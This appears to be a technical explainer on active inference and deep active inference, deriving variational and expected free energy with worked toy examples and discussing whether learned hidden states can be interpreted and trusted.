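# Active inference and deep active inference: how agents learn internal states from observations, and whether those states can be examined and trusted

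## What active inference claims about agents and their models

Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive, learn and act. It treats all three as ways of lowering one quantity, free energy, which measures how poorly an agent's internal model of its environment fits what the agent senses. The theory grew out of neuroscience, chiefly the work of Karl Friston at University College London. Neuroscientists have used it to simulate reading, eye movements, hallucinations and visual neglect (a disorder in which patients ignore one side of what is in front of them), and engineers have used it to control robots. In deep active inference, the agent's model consists of neural networks that learn from raw data such as camera images.

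A deep active inference agent has an internal state, a list of numbers that represents whatever in the environment produced the images it receives. The agent plans with these numbers, but no one chose what each should represent. It is therefore an open question whether anyone can find out what they encode or should rely on them.

### A robot, a camera and a block

A robot arm guided only by a camera has to pick up a block that lies somewhere on a table. A box on the right-hand half of the table blocks part of the camera's view. Each camera image is an observation. The block's position is a hidden state (or latent state), which the robot cannot observe directly but which helps to explain the images. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example of an agent with temperature receptors, where the sensation of warmth is the observation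 and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state.

To infer its position from a camera image, the robot needs a model of how positions produce images. This generative model is a joint probability distribution over observations, hidden states and actions. *pymdp* (2022), which introduced a software library for building such agents, describes it as the agent's probabilistic picture of its environment, based on assumptions about how observations arise and how actions affect the world. The model is called "generative" because one can draw simulated observations from it, such as an image the camera might capture at a given position.

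The literature calls the real table, lamp and lens the generative process, as distinct from the agent's model of them. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* (2021) treats this distinction as fundamental. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a decision maker that cannot see the full state of its surroundings.) The model need not match the process at first. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) informally describes the agent's goal as bringing its model into synchrony with the process.

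A toy version with only two positions shows how the other basic terms fit together. Suppose that, before any image arrives, the model gives the block an even chance of lying on the left or right half of the table. Suppose the model also assumes that the camera misses a block on the right 70 per cent of the time, because of the box, and a block on the left only 10 per cent of the time. An image then arrives with no block in it. Under the model, such an image has probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. Surprise is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, here about 0.92, so less probable images have higher surprise. The term is purely technical and, as Da Costa and colleagues point out, does not imply that the agent consciously experiences anything.

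The right half contributes 0.35 of the total probability of 0.4, so by Bayes' rule the exact posterior probability that the block is on the right is 0.875. Realistic models have far too many possible states for this kind of sum, so the agent uses an approximate posterior. This is a distribution with a convenient shape, such as a bell curve with a mean and a variance, which the agent adjusts until it is close to the exact posterior. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. A robot that ignored the image and stayed at 50–50 would have a divergence of about 0.41 from the exact posterior, while one that moved to 80–20 in favour of the right half would have a divergence of about 0.02. Researchers in this field call probability distributions like these an agent's "beliefs", without implying conviction or opinion.

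### Perception, learning and action

Computing surprise requires the same intractable sum as computing the exact posterior, so agents instead use variational free energy, an upper bound on surprise that they can compute. In *Deep Active Inference*, Ueltzhöffer (2018) writes the core of the theory as a single minimisation of this bound over the agent's current belief, the parameters of its model, and its actuators.

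Perception means adjusting the belief, which happens quickly, with each new observation. In the toy example, it is the move from 50–50 towards 87.5 per cent. Ueltzhöffer suggests that in a brain the firing of neurons carries these fast-changing quantities.

Learning is slower and changes the parameters. If, over hundreds of images, blocks behind the box are visible more often than the model predicts, learning lowers the 70 per cent figure. In a brain, the parameters might correspond to the strength of synapses.

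Action changes the observation and leaves the belief and the model as they are. The robot moves its arm or camera so that the next image is one to which its model assigns high probability. This yields useful behaviour only if the model also assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent is supposed to bring about, such as an image of the block in the gripper. Da Costa and colleagues call this an optimism bias. These prior preferences serve the same purpose as the reward function in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* that the environment has to supply a reward, whereas preferences belong to the agent and go with it into any environment. Somebody still has to write down the preferences or arrange for the agent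 to learn them.

Agents can also act to gain information. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026) sketches a robot football team in which a player whose view of the ball is blocked moves to where it can see better before committing to a play. The robot at the table could likewise swing its camera round the box. Agents weigh this information gain against their preferences using expected free energy, a score for planned courses of action. Authors differ on whether this makes one objective or two. In *Active inference and learning* (2016), action, perception and learning all minimise variational free energy, while Da Costa and colleagues describe two complementary functions, one for past observations and the other for future ones.

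### A principle, a theory and an engineering programme

The literature runs together claims of very different reach, and evidence for one of them is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The free energy principle is a claim about any system that persists. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, start from the question "if things exist, what must they do?", whereas many theories in biology start from what things must do in order to exist. Their answer rests on assumptions that de Vries sets out. A system and its surroundings change under a regular flow plus random noise. Over time they keep to a restricted range of states, with probabilities that do not change. A boundary of sensory and active states, the Markov blanket, separates inside from outside, so that once the state of the boundary is known, the inside holds no further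 information about the outside. It follows from these assumptions that the internal and active states tend to drift towards more probable, and hence less surprising, conditions.

The argument so far does not involve beliefs. They are introduced by interpreting the internal states as encoding a probability distribution over the outside world. De Vries writes that this step is "not forced by the dynamics themselves". Other interpretations are possible, and for an artificial agent, the designer chooses among them.

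Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle with the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball. They write that the principle is not falsifiable as a piece of mathematics, though its postulates may not hold for the real systems it is meant to describe. A researcher gets a falsifiable theory only by committing to a specific generative model.

As a theory of agents, active inference makes claims about the models that brains or machines use and how they compute updates to them. Usage of the name is not quite settled. Da Costa and colleagues apply it both to the general principle and to its process theory, a hypothesis about how brains carry out the principle. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that some researchers doubt the theory can be tested in practice, because they think its predictions differ too little from those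 of other theories, and that others have recently tried to distinguish it from them.

Deep active inference is an engineering programme, judged by whether its agents work. A robot that succeeds at finding a block does not prove anything about how brains work. Nor does the mathematics of persisting systems guarantee that a particular network, trained on particular images, has learned where blocks are.

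### From Friston's notes to the first deep agent

In *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain*, Friston (2012) says he owed the central idea to Geoffrey Hinton, who directed a neighbouring research unit in London in the 1990s. He writes that Hinton turned Bayesian inference, which is generally intractable, into an optimisation problem, using methods that Richard Feynman had developed for statistical physics. After their last conversation before Hinton returned to Toronto, Friston sent him notes on how living things might minimise free energy. Friston never heard back, and published the notes about four years later, in 2005, as the free energy principle. Friston (2006) used the principle to account for features of brain anatomy such as the hierarchy of cortical areas. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* recounts how later work extended it from perception, learning and action to the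 evolution of the brain, and then to the properties of life.

The early agents had models in continuous space and time. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) used one to solve the mountain-car problem without any notion of reward. In this standard test, a car with too weak an engine must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Many decision tasks, however, are choices among separate alternatives, and in the 2010s researchers moved to models with a finite list of states. In 2012, *What is value* used the POMDP framework to show how prior beliefs could replace cost functions, and discrete models of this kind became the usual tool for simulating decisions.

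Ueltzhöffer's paper, first circulated in 2017, again used the mountain car, this time with the first deep active inference agent, whose generative model consisted of neural networks. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes a physical robot that moves objects between a dish and a pan using a model learned from data collected by people. It also notes that the approach remains computationally demanding and that performance still depends heavily on how well the model represents the environment's dynamics.

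### What changes when nobody names the states

To build a discrete agent with the pymdp library, a person first writes down the generative model. For the toy robot, they declare two states, "left" and "right", and fill in a table with the probability of each observation in each state. A second table describes how actions change the state. Learning may later correct the entries, but the row and column labels come from a person, so anyone can use them to read what the robot has inferred.

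No one can write a table with a row for every possible camera image, since even a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. Nor can a builder easily list in advance every state that matters, from shadows to the tilt of the block. Neural networks remove the need for either. Ueltzhöffer explains that they are such flexible approximators that the agent's model no longer has to come from the same mathematical family as the process it models. The builder chooses how many numbers the hidden state has and usually their format, such as a mean and a variance for each, but training determines what the numbers represent. The robot may end up with one number for the block's position, or with position spread across twenty numbers and mixed with the lighting.

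Da Costa and colleagues write that minimising free energy ensures that beliefs about hidden states closely match the true temperature of the heat source, but in their example a person has already decided that the state is a temperature. Mazzaglia and colleagues, who write about deep agents, are more guarded. They say internal states need not mirror the structure of external ones, because their purpose is to explain what the agent senses, and that two agents may organise them differently even when they deal with similar observations. On that view, a deep agent can meet every requirement of the theory and still have no state that a person would recognise as "where the block is".

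### "Examined" and "trusted"

A state can be examined if a person can find out what it encodes. In a hand-built model they can read this from the labels, but in a deep agent they have to run an experiment, such as moving a block while keeping everything else the same and recording which numbers change. Ueltzhöffer instead sampled imagined observations from the trained model to understand the agent's beliefs. These samples show what the model as a whole predicts, but not which of its numbers encodes which fact.

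Trusting a state requires more. The state has to be accurate, meaning that the block is where the robot believes it is. Its stated uncertainty also has to be right. When the robot assigns a probability of 0.875 to the block being in the right half, the block should be there about seven times in eight. Finally, the state has to drive the robot's actions. If the arm instead follows a habit that maps images directly to movements, a correct belief about the block doesn't explain what the robot does, and a person monitoring that belief is watching the wrong thing. One way to check is to change the belief and see whether the arm goes somewhere else.

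Having a model does not guarantee any of this. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on how to characterise agency in AI systems, notes that an active inference agent cannot proceed without some belief about the world, "however correct". Suppose the real box hides a block on the right only 20 per cent of the time, not the 70 per cent that the toy robot's model assumes. After an image with no block in it, the robot would still give a probability of 87.5 per cent for the right half, when the correct figure is about 67. Its two labelled states are easy to examine, but the probabilities it assigns them should not be trusted. A deep agent could have the opposite defect, tracking the block to the millimetre with accurate error bars, but representing it in numbers that nobody has managed to interpret.

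## Perception and learning by minimising variational free energy

Agents with hand-labelled states and deep agents with learned states both form beliefs and correct their models by lowering variational free energy. The short algebraic derivation of this bound shows what we can conclude about an agent's beliefs when we know it has minimised free energy.

### Deriving the bound

The generative model p(o, s) is the joint probability of an observation o and a hidden state s. Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior as p(s|o) = p(o, s) / p(o). The numerator is easy to compute because it is the prior p(s) multiplied by the likelihood p(o|s), the probability of the observation in that state. The denominator is the sum of the numerator over every possible state. In De Vries's example, 80 unknowns can each take ten values, so the sum has 10⁸⁰ terms, about as many as there are electrons in the universe.

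The agent would like its approximate posterior q(s) to have a small KL divergence from the exact one:

KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(s|o)]

Here E_q means an average over states, weighted by q. Substituting p(o, s) / p(o) for the posterior produces a term ln p(o), which does not depend on s and so comes out of the average:

KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] + ln p(o)

The average on the right is the variational free energy, F. It contains only the agent's own belief and the joint probability, which the agent can evaluate for one state at a time. Moving ln p(o) to the other side gives the first useful form:

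F = −ln p(o) + KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o))

Free energy is therefore surprise plus the gap between the belief q and the exact posterior. This gap is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so F can't be lower than surprise and equals it only when q is the exact posterior. The surprise of a given observation doesn't depend on q, so changing q can lower F only by narrowing the gap. Machine learning researchers maximise −F, which they call the evidence lower bound, where "evidence" means p(o).

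This form shows why minimising F works, but an agent cannot use it for the calculation, because both terms contain the intractable p(o). *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) accordingly treats it as a teaching aid and turns to another form for the computation. Splitting the joint probability into p(o|s) and p(s) gives:

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − E_q[ln p(o|s)]

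The first term is complexity, which measures how far the belief has moved from the prior. The second is accuracy, the average log probability of the observation under the states the agent considers likely. Low free energy requires a belief that accounts well for the observation without moving further from the prior than the observation warrants. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to Occam's principle. The sign of the accuracy term varies between papers. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, calls the average error "accuracy", so it should be small, and adds it to complexity.

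A third way of writing F explains the name "free energy". *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) writes F as an energy, −E_q[ln p(o, s)], minus the entropy of q, which measures how spread out the belief is. Helmholtz's free energy in physics has the same form. Without the entropy term, the agent would minimise F by putting all its belief on the single most probable state, and would lose its record of how uncertain it was. Kenny writes that Friston's early papers often conflated variational free energy with the physical kind, which confused many readers, and that active inference does not depend on the connection to physics.

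### A door and a light

Suppose an agent has to infer whether a door is open or closed, and its model gives each state a prior probability of 0.5. Under this model, the agent sees light with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is closed. The agent then sees light.

The joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for an open door and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for a closed one. They add up to 0.55, so surprise is −ln 0.55 = 0.598 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). If the agent leaves its belief at the prior, free energy is

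F = 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.10) = 0.857

The table gives free energy for this belief and for four others, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

| q(open) | Complexity | Accuracy | F | Gap above surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | −0.857 | 0.857 | 0.260 |
| 0.700 | 0.082 | −0.557 | 0.639 | 0.041 |
| 0.818 | 0.219 | −0.379 | 0.598 | 0 |
| 0.950 | 0.495 | −0.181 | 0.675 | 0.077 |
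| 1.000 | 0.693 | −0.105 | 0.799 | 0.201 |

Free energy is lowest at 0.818, the exact posterior (0.45 / 0.55). Moving there from the prior adds 0.219 nats of complexity and improves accuracy by 0.479. Beyond that point, complexity rises faster than accuracy. Going on to 0.95 adds another 0.276 nats of complexity but improves accuracy by only 0.198. Complete certainty that the door is open would explain the light best, but its free energy is 0.799, not much lower than if the agent ignored the light altogether.

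With two states, the agent could have applied Bayes' rule directly. In a larger model, it cannot compute the surprise, so it cannot fill in the last column, but it can still compare beliefs by their free energy.

### Fast updates of beliefs

Agents normally update their beliefs by following the gradient of F, the direction in which it changes fastest, rather than by searching a table of candidate beliefs. In the scheme that Da Costa and colleagues describe, each state has a score that rises or falls according to that gradient. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to one.

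For the door, the calculation reduces to one number, the score for "open" minus the score for "closed". Free energy is lowest when this difference is ln(0.45 / 0.10), or about 1.50. If the difference starts at zero and covers half the remaining distance at each step, the agent's probability for an open door goes from 0.5 to 0.68, 0.76 and 0.79, and settles at 0.818. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that in a brain the scores correspond to the average membrane potentials of groups of neurons, and the probabilities to their firing rates. The process has to finish before the next observation, and they note that human eyes sample a scene about four times a second.

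In a model that extends over time, the belief about any one moment depends on the observation at that moment and on the beliefs about the moments before and after it. Later evidence can therefore change a belief about the past. If somebody walks through the doorway a second after the light appears, the agent becomes more confident that the door was already open when it saw the light. Kenny calls this retrodiction. In the same pass, the agent also infers future states, which it has not yet observed, and uses these predictions for planning.

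A deep agent usually trains an encoder network to output the belief directly instead of computing it in repeated steps, but the training still minimises the same variational free energy, F.

### Slow updates of parameters

So far the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 have been fixed. An agent that is unsure of them can treat them as unknowns and form a belief about them too. In discrete models this belief is usually a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities that is described by a list of counts. Suppose the agent's counts are 9 for light and 1 for darkness when the door is open, and 2 and 8 when it is closed. The average probabilities of light are then 0.9 and 0.2, as if the agent had already watched each kind of door ten times.

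Minimising F with respect to this belief gives a rule for updating the counts. After each observation, the agent increases each state's count for that observation by the probability it assigns to that state. When it sees light and believes with probability 0.818 that the door is open, the open–light count goes from 9 to 9.818 and the closed–light count from 2 to 2.182. The estimated probability of light becomes 0.908 when the door is open and 0.214 when it is closed. Da Costa and colleagues point out that the rule has the same form as Hebbian plasticity, in which a connection between two neurons strengthens when both are active. Because learning is much slower than perception, simulations usually save time by updating the counts only once, at the end of a trial.

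The agent has no access to the true state, so it distributes the counts according to its beliefs. If the door was actually closed, most of the count for this observation has gone into the wrong part of the table. Errors in perception can become errors in the model, which then affect later perception.

Learning can lower surprise itself, which perception cannot. With the new counts, the model gives light a probability of 0.561, so the next light would have a surprise of 0.578 nats, down from 0.598. De Vries gives a larger example, comparing two models of a coin that has landed heads four times in seven tosses. One strongly favours tails, with an average probability of heads of 0.17, while the other is less certain, with an average of 0.38. The less certain model gives the sequence about ten times the probability that the first does, so its surprise is roughly 5.3 nats, against 7.7 for the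 first.

Large counts also make a model harder to change. An agent that had started with counts of 900 and 100 for an open door would have moved its estimate only from 0.9 to 0.9001. Da Costa and colleagues write that this growing confidence is fine while the environment stays relatively constant. For environments that change, they discuss Bayesian model reduction, in which the agent tests whether a simpler model explains its data better and discards parameters it does not need.

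In models with continuous parameters, including neural networks, the agent changes each parameter by a small step in the direction that lowers F, rather than updating counts. It typically averages over many observations before each step. Computing the step can require approximation. In an example from de Vries, the belief over a classifier's weights is Gaussian. The complexity term has an exact formula but the accuracy term does not, so in practice one has to estimate the gradient, for instance from random samples.

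A full treatment also penalises complexity in the parameters by adding to F the KL divergence between the agent's current belief about them and its prior. Mazzaglia and colleagues note that one can leave this term out of the main objective and add it later as regularisation, a penalty that discourages needlessly complicated models. They compare this later step to sleep, in which the brain may eliminate redundant synapses.

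### Predictive coding and precision

A continuous state such as a position has infinitely many values, so the agent cannot store a separate probability for each. The common solution is to make both q and the distributions in the model Gaussian, with the mean of q, μ, as the agent's best estimate. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) shows that free energy then becomes a sum of squared prediction errors, each weighted by its precision, plus terms that depend on the variances.

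Take a robot whose model expects a block 20 centimetres from the edge of a table, with a variance of 4 and hence a precision of 0.25. Its camera reports positions with a variance of 1, and so a precision of 1, and now reports 26 centimetres. The part of F that depends on the estimate is

½ × 1 × (26 − μ)² + ½ × 0.25 × (μ − 20)²

Following the gradient downhill means changing μ in proportion to

1 × (26 − μ) − 0.25 × (μ − 20)

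The first bracket is the sensory prediction error, the difference between the camera's reading and the reading the robot would expect if the block were at μ. The second is the difference between μ and the model's prior expectation. *Collective behavior from surprise minimization* (2023) describes the same trade-off between "sensory" and "model" errors in simulated animal groups. At μ = 20 there is only a sensory error, so the estimate rises. With a step size of 0.4, it moves to 22.4, 23.6 and 24.2, and converges to 24.8, where the two weighted errors are equal at 1.2. This is also the exact posterior mean, because everything in the example is Gaussian and the camera's expected reading equals the block's position.

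Precision determines where the estimate settles. In poor light, with a camera variance of 16, the same reading of 26 would move the estimate only to 21.2. The agent can also learn precision, because F contains the logarithms of the variances. For a precision π and an average squared error e, the relevant part of F is ½(πe − ln π), which is smallest when π = 1/e. Without the logarithm, F would be smallest at a precision of zero, where errors add nothing to it. If the robot finds that the camera's squared error averages 4 (counting its own remaining uncertainty about the position), it lowers the camera's precision from 1 to 0.25. A reading of 26 would then move the estimate to 23, halfway between the reading and the prior. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Predictive Coding*, report that changes in precision may help explain how brains implement attention, by giving some signals more influence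 than others.

Parameters in such a model follow a similar rule. Suppose the robot predicts the camera reading as a gain multiplied by μ, with the gain initially 1. At μ = 24.8, the reading is 1.2 higher than predicted. The gradient for the gain is the weighted error times the estimate, 1.2 × 24.8, or about 30, so a learning rate of 0.0001 would raise the gain to 1.003. Each change depends only on quantities available at the connection being changed, which is one reason neuroscientists find the scheme attractive as an account of learning in the brain.

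Neuroscientists call this process predictive coding, and usually describe it as a hierarchy in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and receives back whatever the prediction missed. Millidge and colleagues trace its influence to a small network that Rao and Ballard simulated in 1999. The network reproduced the behaviour of certain cells in the visual cortex. Each cell covers a patch of the image, called its receptive field, and responds to a bar that ends just outside this patch but not to one that continues well beyond it. A cell that only combined features from within its own patch could not distinguish the two. Friston later interpreted the quantity that Rao and Ballard's network minimised as variational free energy. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) adds that their model kept only a single best estimate, whereas minimising free energy gives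 the whole distribution.

Predictive coding is only one way to minimise free energy. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) lists the additional assumptions behind predictive coding: a hierarchical model, a factorised Gaussian belief, a quadratic approximation to free energy and gradient descent. Evidence for prediction errors in the cortex therefore supports this combination of assumptions, and a failure to find them would not refute the free energy principle. Da Costa and colleagues also call a gradient in the discrete scheme for the door a prediction error, but they warn that it differs from the prediction error in predictive coding.

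Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, tested how well minimising variational free energy tracks a changing state, comparing it with the Kalman filter, the standard exact method for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Over 2,000 time steps, two gradient updates per step were often enough for very accurate estimates, provided the learning rate was large. In those runs, the method already had a correct model of how states produce observations. When it had to learn that model from a random start, its loss fell quickly but its estimates drifted away from the true states.

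### What restricting the belief costs

The derivation of F allows q to take any form, but a practical agent has to choose one. The most common restriction in discrete models is the mean-field approximation, which treats groups of unknowns as independent, so that q(s₁, s₂) = q(s₁)q(s₂). The agent then updates one factor at a time while holding the others fixed, setting the log of each factor to the average of ln p(o, s) under the others, up to a constant. Kenny explains that these updates never make the fit worse and that the procedure always converges, but that it may converge to a local minimum, where no single update improves the fit although a better solution exists elsewhere. The solution the agent reaches can therefore depend on its starting point.

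An agent that treats its beliefs about different states as independent can become certain when its own model implies even odds. Suppose the model assumes that exactly one of a room's two doors is open, with equal probability for each, and the agent sees light that could have come through either. The exact posterior is an even split between "only the left door is open" and "only the right door is open", which independent beliefs cannot express. If the agent gives each door a probability of 0.5 of being open, it also gives a probability of 0.25 to both being open, which its model says is impossible, so free energy becomes infinite. Free energy is finite only if the agent is certain that just the left door is open or certain that just the right door is open. In either case, free energy exceeds surprise by ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and the agent's starting beliefs determine which of the two it settles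 on.

This happens because KL(q ‖ p) heavily penalises belief in possibilities that the posterior rules out, but only lightly penalises leaving out possibilities that it allows. The opposite direction, KL(p ‖ q), would penalise omissions more heavily, but computing it requires averages under the exact posterior, which the agent cannot calculate. Real models seldom contain strict impossibilities, so the effect is usually milder, but mean-field beliefs still tend to be too confident.

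The Dirichlet rule depends on a factorisation of this kind, between the state of the door and the parameters. The agent therefore infers the state from the average of the log probabilities instead of the log of the average probability, and the two differ when counts are low. With ten counts per door, the light would raise the agent's belief that the door is open to 0.848, although the exact answer, allowing for uncertainty about the parameters, is still 0.818. With thousands of counts, the difference almost disappears. Da Costa and colleagues describe less drastic factorisations, which keep some of the dependence between states at successive moments. These give better beliefs but require more computation, and the paper reports that the most recent software it discusses had adopted one of them.

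For continuous states, the agent's belief is usually restricted to a Gaussian, which is symmetric and has one peak. If a box hides the middle of the table and the block could be at either end, a narrow Gaussian over one end typically has lower free energy than a broad one that covers both ends and puts most of its weight between them. Again the agent picks one of two possibilities and assigns it little uncertainty.

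Many implementations use the Laplace approximation, which sets the variance from the curvature of the log posterior at its peak. A sharply curved peak gives a small variance even if the posterior has other peaks. *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain* (2022) sets out the simplifying assumption that q is a very narrow Gaussian, which lets the agent evaluate the energy at the mean alone instead of averaging over states. The Gaussian shape is also an assumption and does not follow from the model. A small variance therefore indicates that the posterior is sharply curved near the estimate, which is weaker evidence than it appears that the block is where the agent places it.

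A restriction on q also affects what the agent learns. Suppose an agent with the original door model cannot move its belief away from 0.5. When it sees light, its free energy is 0.857. In a second model, light appears with probability 0.55 whether the door is open or closed. Surprise is still 0.598, but the light carries no information about the door, so 0.5 is the correct posterior and free energy is also 0.598. Learning by minimising F would therefore push this agent towards the second model, in which the hidden state has no effect on the light.

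De Vries considers this property of free energy an advantage. On his account, surprise measures how well a model represents the environment, the KL term measures how hard the model is to use, and the total matters for a robot with limited time and power. The total is a reasonable criterion for choosing a model that works, but it is less helpful to a person who wants to interpret the hidden states, because a model may score lower only because its states are easier to infer, even if it doesn't describe the environment better.

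### What the minimum guarantees

For a fixed model and a given observation, if q can take any shape and the agent finds the global minimum of F, then q(s) equals the exact posterior p(s|o) and F equals −ln p(o). The belief therefore includes the posterior's uncertainty, with 0.818 for the door and an even split for the room with two doors. If q must belong to a restricted family, the global minimum gives the member with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior, which may still be a poor match. If the agent stops at a local minimum, its belief may not be even the closest member of that family.

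In each case, the posterior comes from the agent's own model. The value 0.818 follows from the numbers 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, whether or not they are accurate for real doors. Minimising F over the parameters as well can improve these numbers, but it still compares the model with the agent's observations, since the calculation never uses the true states.

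## Choosing actions by expected free energy

An agent can compute variational free energy only for an observation that has already arrived. When it plans, it has to compare future observations that depend on what it does. Expected free energy, G, gives each course of action, or policy, a score, and lower scores are better. Most authors use "policy" to mean a fixed sequence of actions, such as "look behind the box, then reach left".

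Computing G requires two distributions. The first, q(o, s|π), forecasts the states and observations that would follow from policy π. The agent obtains it by running its model forward from its current belief. The second, p̃(o, s), describes the outcomes the agent seeks and contains its prior preferences. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) calls these the forecast and target distributions, and assumes that the forecast uses the same observation and transition probabilities as perception. Errors in learning these probabilities therefore distort the agent's plans as well as its perception.

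For one future step, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give the definition

G(π) = E_q[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

where the average runs over the forecast. For a longer policy, the agent adds up G over the steps.

### Two readings of one score

Suppose the agent has preferences over observations, p̃(o), and relies on its own model for what each observation would tell it about the state. The target is then p̃(o, s) = p̃(o) q(s|o, π), and substituting this into the definition gives

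G(π) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − E_q[KL(q(s|o, π) ‖ q(s|π))]

The first term is small when the policy leads to observations the agent prefers. The second term subtracts the policy's epistemic value, which is the expected information gain, measured as the average distance between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. The formula assumes that the agent's approximate posterior will match the exact one.

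Information gain also equals the entropy of the forecast observations minus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew the state. Using this in the formula above produces another reading of the same number:

G(π) = KL(q(o|π) ‖ p̃(o)) + E_q[H(p(o|s))]

Here the KL divergence is the risk, which measures how far the agent's expected outcomes are from its preferred ones. The other term is ambiguity, the average uncertainty about the observation given the state. A camera in poor light has high ambiguity because the same scene could produce many different images.

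An agent with no preferences among outcomes minimises G by choosing the most informative experiment. If no policy offers any information, minimising G means maximising expected utility, with ln p̃(o) as the utility. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) accordingly relates G to both optimal experimental design and Bayesian decision theory.

### A cue and a gamble

Suppose a reward is on the left or the right with equal probability. The agent can look at a cue that reveals the side, or it can gamble on the left. The gamble wins with probability 0.9 if the reward is on the left and 0.1 if it is on the right. The agent's unnormalised log preferences are 2 for a win, −2 for a loss and 0 for either reading of the cue. We subtract ln(e² + e⁻² + 1 + 1) = 2.254 from each so that the corresponding probabilities add up to one.

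The cue therefore has an expected log preference of −2.254. The gamble wins half the time overall, so its expected log preference is 0.5 × (−0.254) + 0.5 × (−4.254), which is also −2.254. Based on preferences alone, the agent has no reason to favour either action.

The actions differ in how much the agent would learn from them. The cue moves the agent's belief from 0.5 to certainty, a gain of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A win or a loss moves the belief only to 0.9 or 0.1, a gain of 0.368 nats.

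| | Cue | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log preference | −2.254 | −2.254 |
| Expected information gain | 0.693 | 0.368 |
| **G** | **1.561** | **1.886** |
| Risk | 1.561 | 1.561 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0.325 |

Both readings give the same totals. In terms of risk and ambiguity, the cue has the lower score because the reward's location fully determines what the cue shows, whereas the gamble can succeed or fail.

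Preference and information are both measured in nats, so one can outweigh the other. If the log preference for a win were 3 instead of 2, the gamble would gain 0.5 nats, more than the cue's advantage of 0.325, and would have the lower score. *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* says that combining both motives in one quantity dissolves the exploration–exploitation dilemma, the problem of when to gather information and when to use it. In practice, whoever sets the scale of the preferences also sets the balance between exploration and exploitation.

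### From scores to actions

The agent turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, q(π) = softmax(−G), and can then sample a policy. The cue's probability is e^(−1.561) / (e^(−1.561) + e^(−1.886)), or about 0.58, and the gamble's is 0.42. These probabilities depend on which options are available, so if the agent could also gamble on the right, with the same score as gambling on the left, the cue would still be the single most likely choice, but its probability would fall to 0.41.

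Many implementations multiply G by a number γ before applying the softmax. A larger γ makes the agent favour the best score more strongly. Although γ is called a precision, it is an inverse temperature, not the inverse of a variance. With γ = 4, the agent chooses the cue over the gamble with probability 0.79, and with γ = 10, the probability is 0.96.

Suppose the agent looks at the cue and learns that the reward is on the left. It can now learn nothing more about the side from either action. The score for gambling on the left falls to 0.654, while the score for looking at the cue again is 2.254, so the agent is likely to gamble. The reward has not moved; only the agent's belief has changed. For this reason, *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* contrasts G, a function of beliefs, with the value functions of reinforcement learning, which assign a value to each state.

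Some agents keep no record of their actions and have to infer them from what they observed. Their policy probabilities are softmax(−G − F), where F measures how well each policy accounts for the observations so far. Instead of following the single most probable policy, an agent can add up the probabilities of all policies that begin with the same action and take the action with the highest total. Four possible actions over four steps give 256 policies, so agents with longer horizons often search a tree of policies instead of scoring every one.

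### Information about states and about parameters

The cue shows the agent which side the reward is on now. If the reward moves after each trial, this information goes out of date and the cue is worth checking again. Other observations show the agent how its environment works, such as how often a gamble pays out. In the literature, novelty is the expected amount of this second kind of information, which is about the model's parameters.

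A fuller version of G subtracts novelty as well:

G = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Some authors use separate novelty terms for the parameters that link states to observations and for those that describe the effects of actions.

Novelty shrinks as the agent gains experience. If an action has two possible outcomes and the model keeps a count of each, one more trial at counts of 1 and 1 has an expected information gain of 0.193 nats about the outcome probabilities. The gain falls to 0.042 nats at counts of 9 and 1, and to about 0.0005 nats at 900 and 100.

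A modeller can treat the same fact as a state or as a parameter. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, use a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue that reveals which. Their model treats the side of the reward, which was a hidden state in the example above, as a parameter that stays fixed for an episode, so novelty helps to draw the agent towards the cue.

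### How preferences are set

A designer must decide whether the agent has preferences over observations or over states. The block-grasping robot could prefer images that show the block in its gripper, or the state in which the block is in the gripper. If the preference is over images, a misleading image satisfies it as well as a real grasp does. Preferences over states avoid this problem, but the designer has to know which state represents "in the gripper", and in a deep agent nobody can know that until training has finished. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* notes that designers of deep agents commonly treat the environment's reward signal as another observation and give the agent a preference for high values.

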